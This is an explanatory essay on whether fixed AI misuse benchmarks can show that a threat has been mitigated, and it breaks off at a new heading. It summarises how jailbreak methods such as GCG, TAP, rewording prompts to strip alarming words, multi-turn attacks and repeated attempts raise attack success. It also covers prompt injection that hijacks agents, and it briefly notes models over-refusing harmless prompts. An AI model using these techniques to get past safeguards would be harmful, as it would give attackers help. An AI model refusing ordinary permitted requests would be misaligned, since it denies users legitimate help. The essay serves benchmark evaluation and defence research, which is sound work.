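# Can fixed AI misuse benchmarks show that a threat has been mitigated when attackers change methods?

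## What is a misuse benchmark, and what does it mean to call a threat mitigated?

A misuse benchmark is a fixed set of harmful requests or recorded attacks that testers run against an AI system to see whether its safeguards work. Misuse means a person deliberately using the system to cause harm, such as by asking a chatbot for help with malware or a chemical weapon. It does not include accidents or cases where the system misbehaves by itself. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop misuse, such as training a model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring accounts, or limiting who gets access. Most of these benchmarks test large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots and coding assistants.

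An attacker who sees one method fail can try another, while a fixed benchmark stays the same. Developers, buyers and regulators still tend to read a good score as a sign that a risk is under control. Whether that inference is justified depends on what the benchmark measured and on what "under control" means, which people rarely define.

### The parts of a benchmark

A typical benchmark consists of harmful requests, methods of attack, a judge and a score. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes all four unusually clearly.

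HarmBench contains 510 requests, called behaviours. Two hundred are plain requests, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 come with a passage of background material, and 110 come with an image. They cover seven subject areas, from cybercrime and chemical or biological weapons to harassment. The team condensed the usage policies of four AI companies, then wrote requests that would break the law or widely held norms. They removed requests that many people would make for innocent reasons. They also considered whether an answer would give an attacker anything new. In a small search test, one author could find answers on Google for half of 20 requests sampled from an older dataset, AdvBench, and for none of 20 HarmBench requests with background material.

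A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help it was trained or configured to refuse. HarmBench includes 18 attack methods, most of which produce jailbreaks. The simplest method is a baseline that sends the request unchanged. Another pastes the request into templates that people have shared online. A method called GCG searches for a string of characters that makes the model more likely to start complying when added to the end of the request. In TAP, a second language model writes a version of the request and rewords it based on the reply, following several lines of rewording at once.

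The judge decides which replies count as harmful. For most requests, HarmBench uses a language model that its team trained for the job. This judge agreed with human labels about 93% of the time on a validation set of 600 replies, compared with about 70% for an older method that mostly looks for stock refusal phrases. HarmBench counts a reply as a success for the attacker if the model clearly tried to help, even if the code it wrote doesn't run. The exception is copyright requests, where the reply has to contain the protected text. So the test generally measures whether a model tries to help, and a model can fail it by giving useless help.

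The score is the attack success rate, or ASR. For a behaviour *y*, an attack method *g* that produces *N* test inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and a target model *f*, it is

ASR(*y*, *g*, *f*) = (1/*N*) Σ *c*(*f*(*xᵢ*), *y*),

where *c* is the judge's verdict, 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. In words, it is the share of attempts that obtained the forbidden result.

Every ASR therefore measures one particular attack, and an average ASR depends on which attacks it includes. Mazeika and colleagues trained one model, R2D2, to withstand GCG. On the 200 plain requests, GCG's success rate against R2D2 was 0%, while TAP's was 76.5%. Seven of the 16 text attacks in the comparison are close relatives of GCG that all search for a string to add to the request, and none of the seven succeeded more than 0.5% of the time. R2D2's unweighted average ASR across all 16 attacks is about 18%, and excluding those seven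 raises it to about 32%.

### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

Fixed tests come from ordinary capability testing. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers hold back a set of test items and reuse it so that results stay comparable. The designers of a fixed misuse benchmark likewise choose the requests and attacks before they see the system under test, and they don't change them in response to it. An adaptive attacker, by contrast, watches how a particular defence reacts and changes method to defeat it.

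HarmBench falls between the two. Its lists of requests and methods are fixed, but GCG and TAP both search against the model they are attacking, so their final wording differs from model to model. However, nobody can respond to the failure of all 18 methods during a HarmBench run by devising a nineteenth. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They concentrated on defences built into the model and mostly set aside external filters, because testing a filter properly requires attacks designed for it. Without such attacks, they write, it is hard to know whether a defence is robust or just "hasn't been adequately tested".

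A single-turn attack is one message, while a multi-turn attack takes place over a conversation, so the attacker can adapt each message to the last answer. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in a web page, email or file, and an AI agent that reads them may act against the user's interests. HarmBench scores replies to single messages, and none of its attack methods is a prompt injection.

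Which of these matter depends on the threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they want, and what access, skill, time and money they have. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute, NIST (2025), similarly sorts attackers by their goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. Access alone makes a large difference, because GCG in its basic form needs the model's internal parameters, which someone using a commercial chatbot doesn't have, while TAP needs only to send messages and read replies.

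### Knowledge tests are not safeguard tests

People often classify two quite different kinds of test as misuse benchmarks. One measures whether a model has dangerous knowledge, and the other measures whether it will share that knowledge.

The best-known knowledge test is WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Its March 2024 edition, described in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), has 4,157 four-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Publishing hazardous questions would have helped attackers, so the questions cover knowledge that leads up to the hazardous material, is closely related to it or is a component of it. Li and colleagues suggest that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but that a model with a high score isn't necessarily unsafe, since it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

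WMDP scores don't measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) found that two models with strong safety training, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answered more than 99.9% of WMDP questions without refusing. The questions are not harmful enough to trigger the models' safeguards, so they can't test those safeguards. Sometimes the scoring method also makes refusal impossible. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a model whose weights anyone can download, followed a standard procedure for the chemistry questions in which the model never writes an answer. Testers instead take whichever of the letters A to D the model gives the highest probability.

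The same report compares Beam with a rival model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on two tests. The Virology Capabilities Test asks about practical laboratory work with viruses, such as why an experiment went wrong, and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Both models scored 52% on its 107 text-only questions, while human experts scored 21.1%. Reflection also ran BioTIER, a safeguard test with 398 high-risk biology requests that a model should refuse and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. Beam refused 64.6% of the high-risk requests and DeepSeek V4 Pro at most 35.9%, a difference that the virology scores did not reveal.

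Knowledge tests have one direct use in mitigation, which is to check unlearning, the removal of hazardous knowledge from a model. If unlearning works, even a successful jailbreak should yield little, and WMDP was designed partly to measure this. Such a test measures what the model can do once its refusals have failed. To find out how often they fail, testers need something like HarmBench, BioTIER or *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a national-security test that pairs adversarial prompts with harmless counterparts.

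### Why testers use fixed benchmarks anyway

Fixed benchmarks are still useful because a shared test and a shared judge remove differences in results that come from how each paper ran its evaluation. Before HarmBench, research on automated attacks used at least nine different set-ups. Mazeika and colleagues showed that, under the scoring rules then common, changing how much text the model was allowed to generate could move the success rate by up to 30%. Two papers could therefore report very different figures for the same attack on the same model.

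It is also cheap. Producing one GCG input took about 20 minutes on a data-centre chip even against a small model, whereas a stored attack costs one query to replay. (Cheapness has its own price: for several methods the HarmBench team swapped in a less expensive attacking model and granted that this might weaken the attacks.)

Repeatability matters most inside a company, where a developer who changes a model every few weeks needs to know whether the last change broke something. Reflection AI ran its own conversational safety test throughout training. The rate at which the model refused harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms during one stage and fell by 4.4% in the next, while its willingness to answer harmless requests fell and then rose. A team of human attackers who tried new tricks at each stage would have struggled to tell whether different results came from changes in the model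 or in their own skill.

A bad score needs little interpretation. If a template that has circulated online for a year still works, anyone who can copy and paste can get through. It is harder to work out what a good score shows.

### Four things a good score might mean

Imagine a company with an assistant that drafts business letters, and a benchmark on fraud. The benchmark has 400 requests for help with scams, each wrapped in five published jailbreaks, which makes 2,000 attempts. The judge marks 20 as successes, an ASR of 1%. The company says it has mitigated the fraud threat. It could mean any of these:

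1. The system passed this test.
2. The system resists these methods.
3. The system resists attackers of a stated kind.
4. The risk of harm is acceptably low.

To support the claim that the system passed the test, a company needs only an honest record of the run and a pass mark it chose before seeing the result.

To say that the system resists the five jailbreaks, the company has to assume that its 400 requests are a fair sample of what fraudsters ask for, and that the jailbreaks would do no better with slightly different wording. The model it sells must have the same version and filters as the one it tested. The company also has to trust the judge, and a judge that disagrees with people about 7% of the time, as HarmBench's did, is a poor tool for measuring a rate of 1%. Careful testers often claim only that a system resists the attacks they tried. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which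 rates commercial models on weapons and hacking requests, reports that some systems resist "the jailbreak families we tested" and calls its standard a minimal bar.

A claim about attackers goes much further. Suppose the company has in mind a fraudster with no technical training, one paid account and a week to spare. It has to assume that the five jailbreaks work at least as well as anything this person would find, invent or be told about in that week, including approaches that take several turns of conversation. It also has to account for repeated attempts, because an ASR of 1% per attempt doesn't mean the attacker has only a 1% chance of succeeding overall. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would give the fraudster a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

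The claim about harm depends on facts outside the model: how many fraudsters there are, how much the assistant adds to what they could get from a search engine or a model with no safeguards (which researchers call uplift), how often banks stop the payment, and how much fraud is tolerable. Yu and colleagues take a first step toward including such facts by multiplying the share of requests a model fails to refuse by how common those requests are in real chat logs. Claude 3 Haiku refused similar shares of self-harm requests (97.8%) and hateful or toxic ones (95.1%), but after this adjustment, the estimated exposure is about 1 in 100,000 queries for self-harm and about 7 in 100,000 for hate and toxicity. These estimates don't account for how much damage each answer does.

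From here on, a certificate of mitigation means a benchmark result that justifies claim 3, about a stated kind of attacker, or claim 4, about harm. Regulators and buyers usually want to know about these two claims. The claims don't have to be established in order, though. A model that answers every harmful request but knows nothing useful could pose little risk, and a developer can argue for low risk without strong safeguards.

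Reflection AI's model Beam failed to refuse about a third of the high-risk requests in BioTIER, but the company still rates its biological-weapons risk as "Limited", meaning the model makes no material difference compared with similar open models. Part of the evidence is a trial in which 20 people without scientific training spent five hours planning the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used a rival model, Kimi K3. Seventeen scored zero, and the average was lower in the Beam group. Reflection says that the result isn't statistically significant and that one participant accounted for most of the Kimi group's points. Because no group worked without AI, the trial better supports the claim that Beam is no worse than Kimi K3 than the claim that either model is safe.

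## How much of the threat do existing benchmarks cover?

Coverage is the share of an attacker's plausible methods that a test contains. Nobody can state it as a percentage because no complete list of those methods exists. Researchers can still examine what existing tests contain, how their designers score them, and whether the scores behave as a measure of safeguards should. Their results suggest most tests check for a narrow set of familiar failures, and some of the best-known ones use requests a real attacker would have little reason to send.

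### What 210 safety benchmarks test

The exposure estimates for Claude 3 Haiku above come from a review of 210 benchmarks by Yu and colleagues. They searched leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and fairness, along with preprints, for benchmark papers with words like "safety", "adversarial" or "bias" in the title or abstract. They coded the papers in batches until new patterns stopped appearing, at around 160, then continued to 210 to confirm this. They ask readers to treat the exact counts as indicative. The review also counts tests of bias, privacy and ethics as safety benchmarks, so misuse tests alone may do somewhat better or worse than the overall figures.

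The team sorted the benchmarks with the Rumsfeld matrix, a risk management tool. It classifies each risk by whether testers are aware of it and whether they understand it.

| Category | Kind of risk | Benchmarks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Documented failures with known triggers | 170 | Fixed sets of known jailbreaks |
| Known unknowns | Failures that testers expect but don't fully understand | 33 | Programs that search for new jailbreaks |
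| Unknown knowns | Problems documented elsewhere but overlooked in safety testing | 5 | Systems meeting data unlike their training data |
| Unknown unknowns | Failures nobody foresaw | 2 | Open-ended searches for unexpected behaviour |

The group of 170 makes up 81% of the tests counted. This percentage doesn't measure how much of the threat benchmarks cover, because a hundred tests that repeat the same attacks cover no more than one of them does. The last row is nearly empty partly because a risk stops being unforeseen once somebody writes a benchmark for it. The split does show that most teams check whether a system fails in ways that someone has already documented, and far fewer look for new ways. GPTFuzz and WildTeaming are two exceptions, though both search for new instances of risks that testers already understand.

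Attackers can change methods, but of the 210 benchmarks, 186 run on a fixed set of data and only 72 state which risks they leave out. If a jailbreak test excludes attacks spread over a conversation without a note saying so, a buyer who sees only the score may assume the test included them and rely on it for those attacks.

### From a refusal rate to a harm

In 166 of the benchmarks (79%), the main or only result is the share of replies that pass or fail. This scoring can count a reply with a few mildly useful facts the same as a reply with a working plan, as one failure each. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish between levels of severity. Yu and colleagues found a principled reason for the levels, such as an industry standard or earlier research, in 14 of those.

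A pass rate is a proxy measure, something easy to count that stands in for the outcome that matters. In safety testing it is usually a proxy for another proxy, because designers write prompts to represent an abstract aim, such as preventing misuse, and then reduce the model's replies to a number. Each step can weaken the link between the number and the harm. Yu and colleagues give the example of a toxicity score that falls by about half, from 0.48 to 0.23. Nobody has checked the scale against harm, so nobody knows whether users then encounter half as much harm.

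They also work through what it would take to get from a benchmark score to a cost in dollars. Their example is copyright. On HarmBench's copyright requests, GPT-4 Turbo failed 0.6% of the time. They multiply this by four other estimates:

- about 1% of queries in real chat logs look like jailbreak attempts
- about 0.2% of infringements lead to legal action
- a medium-sized platform handles about 3.6 million queries a year
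- the average damages are about $31,600

The result is roughly $14,000 a year, which Yu and colleagues present as an order-of-magnitude illustration. The estimate is crude because it treats every jailbreak attempt as an attempt to get copyrighted text.

Still, the benchmark supplies only one of the calculation's five factors, and that factor is the one an attacker can change most directly. If somebody found a method that raised the real failure rate from 0.6% to 60%, the expected cost would rise to about $1.4 million a year, but the score on the fixed test would stay the same. Yu and colleagues suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in use and adding a safety margin, as engineers do when they design a bridge to hold more than its expected load. This makes sense for a determined attacker, who can choose whatever method works best, but less sense for ordinary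 users, who may never send anything as hostile as the test prompts.

### Does the score measure the safeguards?

This is a question of construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the thing the test is meant to measure. A reasoning test has low construct validity if models can pass it by recalling answers, and so does a misuse test if models can pass it for reasons that have little to do with stopping misuse.

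Bean and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most of these benchmarks measure abilities such as reasoning or coding, so the percentages don't apply directly to misuse tests. Misuse tests may be harder to get right, though, because Bean and colleagues also found that alignment benchmarks often target ideas with contested definitions, such as harmlessness.

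Misuse benchmarks are also hard to sample well. Bean and colleagues recommend that designers define the full space of tasks and then take a random or stratified sample from it. Their example of a test that wasn't sampled this way is AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model that does well on it may still fail with larger numbers. The designer of a misuse test can sample at random from a list of crimes, but not from all the ways of asking for help with them, because attackers keep inventing new ways to ask.

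One practical check on a benchmark is to see what else its scores correlate with. In *Safetywashing*, their term for passing off improvements in general capability as improvements in safety, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) did this for a range of safety benchmarks. They collected dozens of models' results on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and used principal component analysis to find the single scale along which the models differed most. That scale captured about 71% of the variation among chat models, and each model's position on it became its capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched, from 100% for the same order to −100% for the reverse.

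Many safety benchmarks largely measure capability. MT-Bench, which researchers used to measure how well a model satisfies human preferences, had a correlation of 78.7% with capability. A companion post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, reports that around half of the benchmarks had a high correlation. A developer could improve its scores on those just by training a larger model.

Misuse tests, by contrast, correlated negatively with capability. The correlation was −31.4% for resistance to jailbreaks that people had written and shared, and −28.4% and −42.8% for resistance to the automated attacks GCG and TAP. More capable models were, if anything, somewhat easier to jailbreak. The correlations for WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge test, were between −81% and −88%, which is unsurprising because capable models know more and Ren and colleagues counted hazardous knowledge as unsafe. So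 the charge of safetywashing mostly doesn't apply to jailbreak tests. But Ren and colleagues note that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good. A list of random numbers would have a low correlation too.

Later results with newer models are broadly similar. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed 48 of the benchmarks. Scores on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability scores than to one another. Refusal scores were an exception, but the correlations between the rankings from different refusal benchmarks varied widely and were often near zero or negative. A buyer who chose the top model on one refusal test could therefore find it in the middle of the list on another. Desai and colleagues caution that the tests aren't necessarily badly made, since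 safety may have several dimensions. If it does, a pass on one of these tests gives the buyer information about only one dimension.

The same problem appears with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared three agent-safety benchmarks on 18 models released in 2024 or 2025. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, ranked safest on AgentHarm, which asks agents to carry out harmful tasks, but second to last on InjecAgent, which tests resistance to prompt injection. AgentHarm's scoring may partly explain this difference. The version Wang and colleagues used measures how much of the harmful task the agent completed, so an agent that agrees to help but fails looks safe. HarmBench instead counts the attempt, whether or not it succeeds.

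Tests of similar things can still agree. After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test. But they had only 19 models, so the plausible range was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. They were already wary of small samples because an apparent trade-off between two of the benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, had disappeared when they looked at 18.

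### Alarming words and repeated requests

Golchin and Wetter (2026) argue in *Intent Laundering* that refusal benchmarks largely measure whether a model reacts to alarming words, rather than whether it resists misuse. Both work at Labelbox, which sells data for training and testing AI models. They found AdvBench and HarmBench full of phrases like "steal confidential information" and "without getting caught", and argue that even an unskilled criminal would rarely write like that. They support this with earlier work on attacks rather than records of real misuse, so it is still unclear how many attackers are this blunt.

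Their experiment doesn't depend on the answer. They removed near-duplicates, had a language model rewrite each remaining request to remove the alarming language but keep the harmful aim, and sent both versions to ten models. They later repeated the experiment with a third dataset, StrongREJECT. The table shows the average attack success rates.

| Dataset | Requests | Original wording | Rewritten |
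|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.55% | 79.10% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.54% | 88.06% |

GPT-4o answered none of the original AdvBench requests and 81% of the rewritten ones. The scoring was also stricter for the rewritten requests, because a reply counted as a success only if the judge found it both unsafe and usable in practice.

These numbers have limitations. The rewriting changed the setting of some requests as well as their vocabulary, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. The same model, GPT-5.1, wrote the new versions and judged the replies, though Golchin and Wetter also compared its verdicts with human ones. Developers have since released newer models than the ten tested. But only a very inaccurate judge could account for a rise of almost 70 percentage points or more on every dataset. The low scores on the original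 requests seem to have come largely from their wording, which an attacker can easily change.

The stock phrases also make many of the requests nearly identical. Golchin and Wetter converted each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. More than 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests had a similarity of 0.95 or higher to at least one other request. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench's requests were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. HarmBench had far fewer duplicates, 16% at that threshold, though a matching sample of mathematics problems had only 3.5%.

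Near-duplicate requests affect a benchmark's score because each one counts separately. When Golchin and Wetter merged close duplicates in AdvBench, it shrank from 520 requests to 207. A developer that reports a 99% refusal rate on the full set has therefore tested far fewer than 520 distinct ideas, and a model that handles one common idea well gets credit for it many times.

Benchmarks also share test items. Of StrongREJECT's 313 requests, 25 come directly from AdvBench, and Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of the benchmarks they reviewed reused data from existing ones. Reuse raises the chance of contamination, in which test items end up in a model's training data. Just as a contaminated model can recall the answers to a knowledge test, it may have learned to refuse the particular requests in a misuse test without learning to refuse others like them. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban,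 2026), a survey of 373 studies, concludes that exposure to test items can make models look better at handling new material than they are. Outsiders can't easily tell how much this inflates refusal scores, because developers rarely publish the harmful requests they train on.

### When the judge is wrong

Even when a benchmark's requests are realistic and varied, its scores depend on the judge that grades the responses. The judge is often another language model, and models vary widely in how well they recognise harm. R-Judge, the third benchmark in the study by Wang and colleagues, measures a closely related skill. The model being tested reads 571 records of what an AI agent did and judges whether each one is unsafe. The 18 models scored between 0.51 and 0.85 on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsafe records caught and the share of harmless ones cleared. Random guessing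 would score 0.5.

R-Judge's headline score hides some of this. It uses F1, a common measure that combines how many of a judge's alarms are correct with how many of the unsafe records it catches. F1 gives no direct credit for recognising a harmless record. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a judge that answers "unsafe" every time scores

F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a judge that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, even though all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly labeled 97% of the safe records but scored 0.702, only slightly higher than labeling everything unsafe.

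A judge's errors have a large effect on a misuse score when real successes are rare. Let *p* be the true attack success rate, *s* the share of real successes that the judge catches, and *f* the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The reported rate is then

*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

Suppose 1% of attacks on a system succeed, and the judge catches 90% of the successes but wrongly flags 2% of the failures. The measured success rate will be about 2.9%, and most of the counted successes will be false alarms. Now suppose 10% of attacks on another system succeed, and the judge never raises a false alarm but catches only 30% of the successes. The measured rate will be 3%, almost the same as for the first system, although attacks on the second succeed ten times as often.

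A team can correct for this if it knows *s* and *f*, which it can estimate by having people label a sample of replies. But both numbers depend on the attack. Replies to a new kind of attack may look different from those in the sample, and the judge may miss more of them. In Yu and colleagues' small demonstration of a mental-health benchmark, the model judge agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of 30 replies. They disagreed mainly when the expert saw a meaning that the words didn't state openly. This weakness is worrying in a misuse judge because people who want to avoid detection have good reason to leave things unstated.

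The method of judging can influence results more than the subject of the test. Desai and colleagues looked at benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and asked what made two of them rank models in a similar order. Whether both used a language model as the judge strongly predicted this. Once they accounted for that, testing the same concept no longer made two benchmarks' rankings more similar. The judges may still have been right, because tests with a model as judge also ask for free-form answers, and models may behave differently when they write freely than when they pick from a list. But agreement between two misuse benchmarks with the same kind of judge is weaker confirmation than it appears.

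### One message at a time

Yu and colleagues found that 143 of their 210 benchmarks (68%) rely on isolated single-turn exchanges. One reason is that multi-turn tests take more computing power, which is why Desai and colleagues left them out of their study. Multi-turn tests are also hard to write in advance, because the designer doesn't know how the model will answer the first message. The test must either ignore the model's answers or include something that can react to them, such as a person or another model. A list of single messages is therefore the simplest test to store and repeat.

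FORTRESS, by Knight and colleagues, shows how much better a list of single messages can be. Experienced human attackers wrote its prompts, 500 of which are public. The prompts cover weapons of mass destruction and explosives, political violence and terrorism, and criminal and financial activity, categories that follow US and international law. The data company Scale AI runs a leaderboard for FORTRESS that also uses private prompts, so that developers can't train on the whole test.

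Each harmful prompt has its own rubric of four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the reply contains information someone could act on. Three language models answer the questions by majority vote. A reply's risk score is the percentage of questions answered "yes", and a model's overall risk score is the average across all prompts. This addresses two of the faults above, because the judges answer concrete questions instead of a vague one about harm, and a partly useful reply counts for less than a complete one. One weakness is that all three judges are also ranked on the leaderboard, though none of them can settle a question alone.

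An average risk score of 20 could mean that every reply contained a fifth of what the rubric covered, or that one reply in five contained all of it and the rest contained none. A system that behaved the second way would be much more useful to an attacker, who needs only one complete answer.

Each harmful prompt has a harmless twin on a similar topic, such as the history of a crime in place of a plan to repeat it. Without the twins, a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything. Desai and colleagues did find that models with higher refusal scores tended to do worse on tests of excessive refusal. In the rankings with both scores, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score, 12.96, but refused 21% of the harmless prompts. OpenAI's o3 had a similar risk score, 16.01, and refused only 7%, which suggests that a model can be fairly cautious without refusing a fifth of harmless prompts.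 The June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro refused fewer than 2% of them but had a risk score of 61.68.

FORTRESS still leaves out most of what an attacker can do after a refusal. Its public prompts are all single messages, and nobody rewords them when they fail, asks a follow-up question, or splits the task into parts that each look harmless. It tests the model's replies but not the account monitoring or access limits around the model. Its private prompts make it harder to train on the test, but they are also fixed during a run.

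A benchmark may also have a limited life. Scale AI ran an earlier misuse leaderboard, *Adversarial Robustness*, with 1,000 single-message prompts written by ten full-time attackers, and retired it in January 2025. A company that had passed it would now have a result from a test that Scale AI no longer uses. Retirement is fairly common in this field. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning that the top models' scores were too close together to tell the models apart.

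In 91.5% of cases, Scale AI's attackers wrote the old prompts without a particular model in mind, so that the prompts wouldn't favor one company's system over another's. FORTRESS serves the same aim with prompts developed against a balanced mix of leading models. Both approaches make rankings fairer, but they have a deeper limit in that a real attacker will keep working on whichever system they are targeting.

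## What can a test score prove about attacks that were not tried?

Suppose testers send 500 harmful prompts to a system and none of them gets a harmful answer. The true success rate could still be above zero, because the testers may have been lucky. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time is the solution of

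(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If none of 500 prompts succeeds, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 0.6%. To lower that bound to one in a million, they would need to run three million prompts without a success.

The bound assumes that the prompts are independent random draws from the attempts the system will face later. Benchmarks violate this assumption even when attackers don't adapt. Golchin and Wetter found only 207 distinct requests among AdvBench's 520. If only those 207 count as separate draws, a clean run supports a bound of about 1.4% instead of 0.6%. An unreliable judge also weakens the bound. If the judge detects only 30% of real successes, a clean run of 500 prompts is compatible with a true success rate of 2%. Testers can fix both problems with better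 sampling and more careful labelling, but neither fix helps if attackers later change their methods.

### When attackers change the mix

Imagine a defence that stops every harmful request sent as a single message, but fails against 40% of attacks that build up over a conversation. The benchmark contains only single messages, so its attack success rate is 0%. If a share *w* of real attempts use conversations, the overall success rate is

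(1 − *w*) × 0% + *w* × 40%.

When 5% of attempts use conversations, the overall rate is 2%. If attackers notice that conversations work and move 90% of their attempts there, the rate rises to 36%. The defence hasn't changed, and the benchmark result is still correct for single messages.

A bigger benchmark of the same kind wouldn't help. If none of 50,000 single-message attacks succeeded, the upper bound on the success rate would fall to 0.006%, but only for a method that most attackers have abandoned. Sampling from real attempts is better. If 5% of attempts used conversations, a random sample of 500 would include about 25 of them, and about ten of those would succeed. But if only one attempt in 1,000 used a conversation, there would be a 61% chance that the sample contained none. The method could still become popular as soon as somebody described it on a forum.

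The relevant figure for an attacker who knows about both routes is therefore closer to 40% than to any average. It may not be exactly 40%, because conversations take more time than single messages and some attackers won't bother with them. An average weighted by past use stops being a reasonable forecast once a defence succeeds, because attackers then have a reason to change methods.

### Trying again

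Attackers can also repeat a method that usually fails. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

This formula gave the fraudster's 63% earlier, with *p* at 1% and *k* at 100. If a system passes all 500 prompts, the test still can't rule out an attack success rate of 0.6%. At that rate, an attacker has a 45% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts and a 95% chance within 500. A clean result therefore gives little reassurance about an attacker who can try as many times as the testers did.

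Real success rates vary from task to task. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used AgentDojo, a test suite in which an AI agent does office, travel or banking tasks and comes across hidden malicious instructions. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the success rates are out of date. CAISI looked at five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom for them. On a single attempt, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%.

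If every attack had a 57% chance of success on each attempt, 25 attempts would almost always include at least one success, because the chance of all 25 failing is 0.43²⁵, or less than one in a billion. Even with a 10% chance per attempt, 93% of attacks would succeed at least once in 25 attempts. The 20% that failed all 25 times must therefore come largely from cases where the attack hardly ever works. For example, both averages would fit if attacks worked about 71% of the time in four-fifths of cases and never in the rest. CAISI also found large differences between tasks.

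Applying the formula to an average rate therefore overstates how much repetition helps an attacker across a varied set of tasks. The average also hides the tasks where the attacker needs very little repetition. In CAISI's results, one such task was getting the agent to download and run a malicious script, which can enable many other attacks. Repetition is also a crude way to adapt. With attacks designed for this particular model, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute raised the success rate in one set of tests from 11% to 81%.

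### Forecasting from near misses

A test run with no successful attacks may still contain useful evidence, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A prompt that it nearly always refuses might work once in 10,000 tries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. They measured these probabilities on a small set of prompts and used them to forecast how a model would respond to a much larger set.

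When prompts have different probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the chance that at least one of them works when each is sent once is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

A few unusually effective prompts often account for most of this risk, so the team forecast the top of the range. They used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. They turned each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*). If one prompt in *n* has a score of ψ or more, then for high scores

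log(1/*n*) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*.

This is a straight line, so the team fitted *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the small set and extended the line.

For example, suppose the most effective of 100 prompts works once in a million tries (10⁻⁶), and the most effective of 1,000 works once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If the trend follows a straight line, the exponent shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in prompts, so the best of 10,000 should work about 0.2% of the time, and the best of 100,000 about 1.7%. This forecast would give some warning to a developer who had seen only failed attacks.

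Jones and colleagues tested the method on machine-written requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the most effective of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their tests of this kind, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. A forecast that is too low makes a system look safer than it is. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than generating and grading whole answers. In a smaller experiment with whole answers, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the best prompt would work in more than half of attempts.

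The method assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues say that they studied attackers who don't adapt, and that real attackers may adjust their prompts to the model. In the example, 1.7% is a forecast for the best of 100,000 prompts from one generator. A person who invents a new jailbreak could write a prompt that works half the time, and the original 1,000 prompts would not reveal it. The method is better suited to predicting whether a failure too rare to appear in a trial will appear once millions of people send similar requests.

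### Counting kinds of attack nobody has seen

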